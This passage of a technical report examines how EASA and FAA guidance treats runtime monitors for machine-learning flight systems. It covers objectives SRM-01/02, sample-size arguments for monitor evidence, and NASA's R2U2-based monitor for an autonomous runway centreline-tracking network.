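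The second half of the claim, that the network saves some aircraft that the fallback would lose, needs evidence about the network itself. Alexander and colleagues propose simulating damage that the conventional controller cannot handle and checking whether the adaptive one can. They expect that a developer can at most argue that the simulated cases are credible and challenging.

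## What aviation regulators and standards let a runtime monitor count for

As of late 2026, the European regulator's guidance covers only networks that have stopped learning before approval, so it would rule out a developer's use of that argument before the simulations were considered. The guidance gives runtime monitors a role, but they can't lower the standard of evidence that the network itself has to meet.

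### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance on machine learning in concept papers. They are not binding, but EASA can apply them to a particular certification project while it prepares formal rules. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. Both of the F-15's learning networks would therefore have been out of scope.

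EASA also limits how critical a network's task may be, so freezing these networks' weights would not have been enough. Development assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. For supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples with known answers, EASA will initially accept no machine-learning items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, it will accept only level D. A network that can move an aircraft's control surfaces far enough to lose the aircraft would normally be level A.

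In conventional systems, an independent monitor can sometimes justify a lower level for the component it protects. EASA does not allow this for items inside what it calls an AI/ML constituent, the group of hardware and software that contains the network. It says it will revisit the restriction when it has more experience. Until then, a developer cannot make a level B network eligible by using a monitor to lower it to level C.

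A monitor can count towards safety risk mitigation, one of the four parts of EASA's framework. EASA accepts that a developer may be unable to meet every objective for assuring and explaining a network, and that the remaining risk may need separate treatment. In the 2021 issue, objective SRM-01 requires the developer to decide whether the evidence on learning assurance and explainability is sufficient or mitigation is necessary, and SRM-02 requires the developer to establish any necessary mitigation. A monitor can thus compensate for a shortfall that the developer has identified and justified, but EASA always requires a full safety assessment.

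Issue 02 also calls for two kinds of monitoring that need not trigger any action in flight. The first checks input data in service against the operational design domain, which also guides the choice of training data. A novelty detector is well suited to this check. For the second, the system must record data so that engineers can track its safety over time and investigate accidents.

The formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to bring the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the first proposal does not permit online learning during operations in certified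 environments. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented change process. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records.

An error bar or novelty detector could supply such indicators. If the share of frames flagged as novel rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent after an airline fitted a new type of sensor, engineers would have a reason to investigate and perhaps retrain the network. But this process takes weeks or months, and a pilot with a jammed stabilator needs the correction within seconds. The proposal therefore allows a network to learn from service, but too slowly to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft, which was part of the appeal of learning.

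EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The announced additions include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, and a developer can freeze the network before flight, so adding it does not allow networks to learn in service.

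A personal essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two further ideas in the proposed issue, which a developer should check in the original. The first is that a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. This resembles the comparative argument of Alexander and colleagues, but EASA would not allow the reduction for the most catastrophic failures, the ones a damage-tolerant controller is meant to prevent. The second is an independent "operational oversight system" that, as the essay describes it, would take over a human supervisor's role during operation in advanced automation but would not replace verification beforehand.

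In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also suggests asking what validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

### The FAA roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out a strategy but has no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile.

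In slides for an advisory committee, the FAA (2024) describes learned AI as creating deterministic algorithms. Santhanam's argument implies that learning AI can be deterministic too, so the more important difference is that engineers can test the version of learned AI that will fly. The FAA still expects applicants to demonstrate development assurance for the software, the system and the aircraft, and plans to use existing regulation as far as possible. The guiding principles in the slides include no credit for runtime monitoring.

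The FAA is also sponsoring research into other forms of evidence. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues develop an approach to machine learning based on "overarching properties". The developer argues that the requirements describe what the system should do, that the system meets them, and that anything else it does is acceptably safe. This argument replaces a long list of objectives. A monitor could support the last claim by keeping unintended outputs from reaching the controls, but the developer would have to make the argument before approval.

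EASA also plans to draw on the industry standard when it decides how developers can meet the objectives. The joint committee responsible for the standard set June 2026 as the target for publication, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft had just gone out for comment, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). There is no clear public sign that the committee met its target. EUROCAE has scheduled supporting information for June 2027, along with a report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning. Because that technique is getting a separate analysis, a developer would need to check the final text before assuming that the standard covers learning in service or gives credit for monitoring it.

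### Evidence for one EASA objective

Objective SRM-02 is the most direct way an error bar and a novelty detector could count as evidence. Suppose a frozen network estimates an aircraft's angle of attack from other sensors, as a backup for a failed probe, and the safety assessment puts it at level C. Few of the training flights reached high altitude, so the developer cannot fully meet objective LM-04, which is to provide quantifiable guarantees that the network will perform well on new data. For SRM-01, the developer would document this shortfall and the resulting risk that the crew sees an estimate more than 2 degrees wrong without any warning.

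For SRM-02, the developer would submit evidence about each monitor.

| Evidence | Error bar | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rule | The bar is wider than ±2 degrees | The input lies outside the boundary |
| Link to the operational design domain | Map of the bar's width across the domain | Comparison of the boundary with the domain's limits |
| Accuracy in healthy flight | How often the bar contains the true angle on withheld flights, by altitude | Share of frames rejected on withheld flights |
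| Known blind spot | Wrong angles in the training data | Familiar inputs that produce wrong outputs |

The developer would also have to test the monitors together on cases where the network is wrong. A common target for a major failure, the category usually associated with level C, is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the network makes an error of this severity once in 1,000 hours, the monitors can together miss at most one such error in 100. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs 299 independent errors without a miss, by the same calculation as in the previous section. This test is feasible at the levels of criticality EASA accepts, whereas the earlier example needed 300,000 trials.

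Suppose the novelty detector catches 240 of the 299 errors and the error bar catches 55 of the remaining 59. The four misses are 1.3 percent of the total, but the true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent, three times the limit. The developer could exclude high altitude from the operational design domain, retrain the network or improve the monitors. Any of these changes would require new test cases, because the developer would have used the old ones to choose the change.

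To show that false alarms occur no more than once in ten hours, the developer also needs about 30 hours of representative healthy flight without one. The submission must cover what happens after an alarm, because EASA expects the concept of operations to include degraded modes. In this case, the display might remove the estimate, and the crew would need a tested procedure for flying without it.

The novelty detector may not qualify as conventional software, because EASA reserves that category for software that contains no machine-learning model. SVDD fits its boundary to unlabelled flight data, so a reviewer could reasonably classify the detector as unsupervised learning, which EASA initially accepts only at level D. The detector would then be ineligible to protect a level C function. Engineers could avoid this by calculating fixed limits on the ground and using conventional code to check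 them in flight.

### A monitor for runway centreline tracking

Johann Schumann, who built the Confidence Tool with Gupta, later worked on a monitor of this kind with Yuning He of NASA Ames. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, their 2024 paper, describes its use on an uninhabited aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A camera on the right wing sends images to a deep neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. All the tests took place in the X-Plane flight simulator.

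The analysis before deployment uses a program called SYSAI. It runs the simulator, fits a statistical model to the results and chooses the next run that should be most informative, often one near the boundary between success and failure. It then describes the safe region with a simple shape such as an ellipse. During operation, a second program, R2U2, checks rules based on these shapes and on the recent history of the signals. If a rule fails, the system can switch to another network or to a conventional fallback. This extends the runtime assurance architecture described earlier.

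He and Schumann list 19 objectives from EASA's 2021 paper and write that SYSAI can help with most of them. The objectives range from defining the system and checking the training data to evaluating the trained network. They use the monitor's rules to address SRM-01 and SRM-02. For LM-04, they present success rates and performance maps but no generalisation guarantee. A developer following their list would have to update it, because EASA has since renumbered some objectives. For example, CO-04 covered the functional analysis in 2021 but covers the concept of operations in Issue 02.

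The 2021 paper covered only Level 1 systems. He and Schumann describe Level 1 using a scale for driver assistance in cars, but EASA has its own scale, on which Level 1 leaves every action to a person. A system that steers an aircraft is at least Level 2, and it is Level 3 if nobody supervises it closely enough to override it at any time. Issue 02 covers Level 2 but not Level 3.

The monitor reads its signals once a second and evaluates about 30 rules. These are some of them:

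| Condition that breaks a rule | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is well to the right and keeps pointing right for 10 seconds | It is leaving the runway |
| Both network outputs stay constant for too long | The image or the network has frozen |
| An output changes too quickly | The network is behaving erratically |
| The distance from the centreline oscillates | The aircraft is weaving or vibrating |
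| Something blocks a critical part of the image | There is dirt on the lens |
| The local time is before 9:00 or after 14:30 | The light is unsuitable |

Some of these rules address weaknesses of the F-15 estimates. SVDD can classify a frozen signal as normal, but the second rule detects it. The oscillation rule checks for behaviour that an error bar on each F-15 network would probably not have shown.

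The rules that use the network's own estimates can miss its errors. If the aircraft drifted towards the grass but the network still placed it on the centreline, the first rule would not detect the drift. He and Schumann add a navigation system such as GPS as a second source but do not treat its measurements as verified. The camera rules are more independent because they examine the image instead of the network's answer.

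The ten-second delay also gives the aircraft time to drift further from the centreline. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, an earlier account of the same project by He, Schumann and Yu, includes an example rule that limits the taxi speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. To keep it within 40 feet (12.2 metres) of the centreline, the ten-second count would have to start when the aircraft was no more than 3.5 metres away, even if the response were immediate.

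### What the centreline tests found

He et al. varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, and about half stayed within 40 feet. The aircraft did much better when it started to the left of the centreline than to the right. The monitor therefore includes a rule that the starting position and heading must lie inside the safe region that SYSAI found.

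The time of day had a large effect because the designers had trained the network only on images from 9 in the morning. Earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. He and colleagues found satisfactory performance only between about 9:00 and 13:00, while He and Schumann reported that performance dropped after 14:00. The monitor's limit of 14:30 is later than both times, so it would let the system run for at least part of the period in which the system performed badly. Clock time is also only a substitute for the sun's position relative to the runway, which depends on the season and the runway's direction.

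Dirt on the lens caused failures mainly when it covered particular areas, such as the horizon or the ground near the front wheel. The monitor compares the position of each spot with a map of these areas, because raising an alarm for every spot would give many false alarms. Of the two networks that He and Schumann compared, the first performed better overall but the second was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to the second when a spot appears in an area that is critical for the first.

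Another rule selects the first network when the aircraft is far enough to the right, because the second makes larger errors there. If dirt also covers a critical area, the two rules select different networks, and He and Schumann do not state which takes priority. The two papers also do not give the monitor's false-alarm or miss rate, or show whether switching networks increased the number of successful runs. For SRM-02, a reviewer would need those results as well as the rules.

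The monitor uses probability less than Schumann's earlier tool did. R2U2 can calculate probabilities, but He and colleagues did not use this ability in their tests. *Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components* (He and Schumann, 2022) leaves a fully statistical monitor, with confidence levels, to future work.

### What changes when the network is fixed

The centreline networks do not learn during operation. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so a map based on 500 runs would take 25 hours. The map is valid as long as the network and the rest of the system stay the same. If the network learned while the aircraft taxied, the map would be out of date by the end of the first runway.

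The rule for switching networks also depends on neither network changing. The monitor switches to the second network for certain dirt patterns because that network handles them better. If both networks kept learning, the first could become better at those patterns, and the monitor would still switch to the second.

An error bar is also easier to check when the network is fixed. If the developer freezes the Hessian along with the weights, the bar's width depends only on the current input. Engineers can calculate that width across the whole operational design domain before flight and compare it with the network's measured errors. The F-15's network kept learning in flight, so the same input could later produce a different output and error bar.

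Freezing the network also limits how it can respond to a new problem. Because He and Schumann knew to simulate dirt, fog and poor light, they could prepare for them. Neither network can learn a new correction, so the monitor usually responds by switching networks or no longer using them. As He and colleagues note, a monitor can also read a network's internal values, which would be important if the network adapted during operation. The Confidence Tool and the validity index were designed to assess such values, but EASA's current guidance does not cover networks that adapt during operation.
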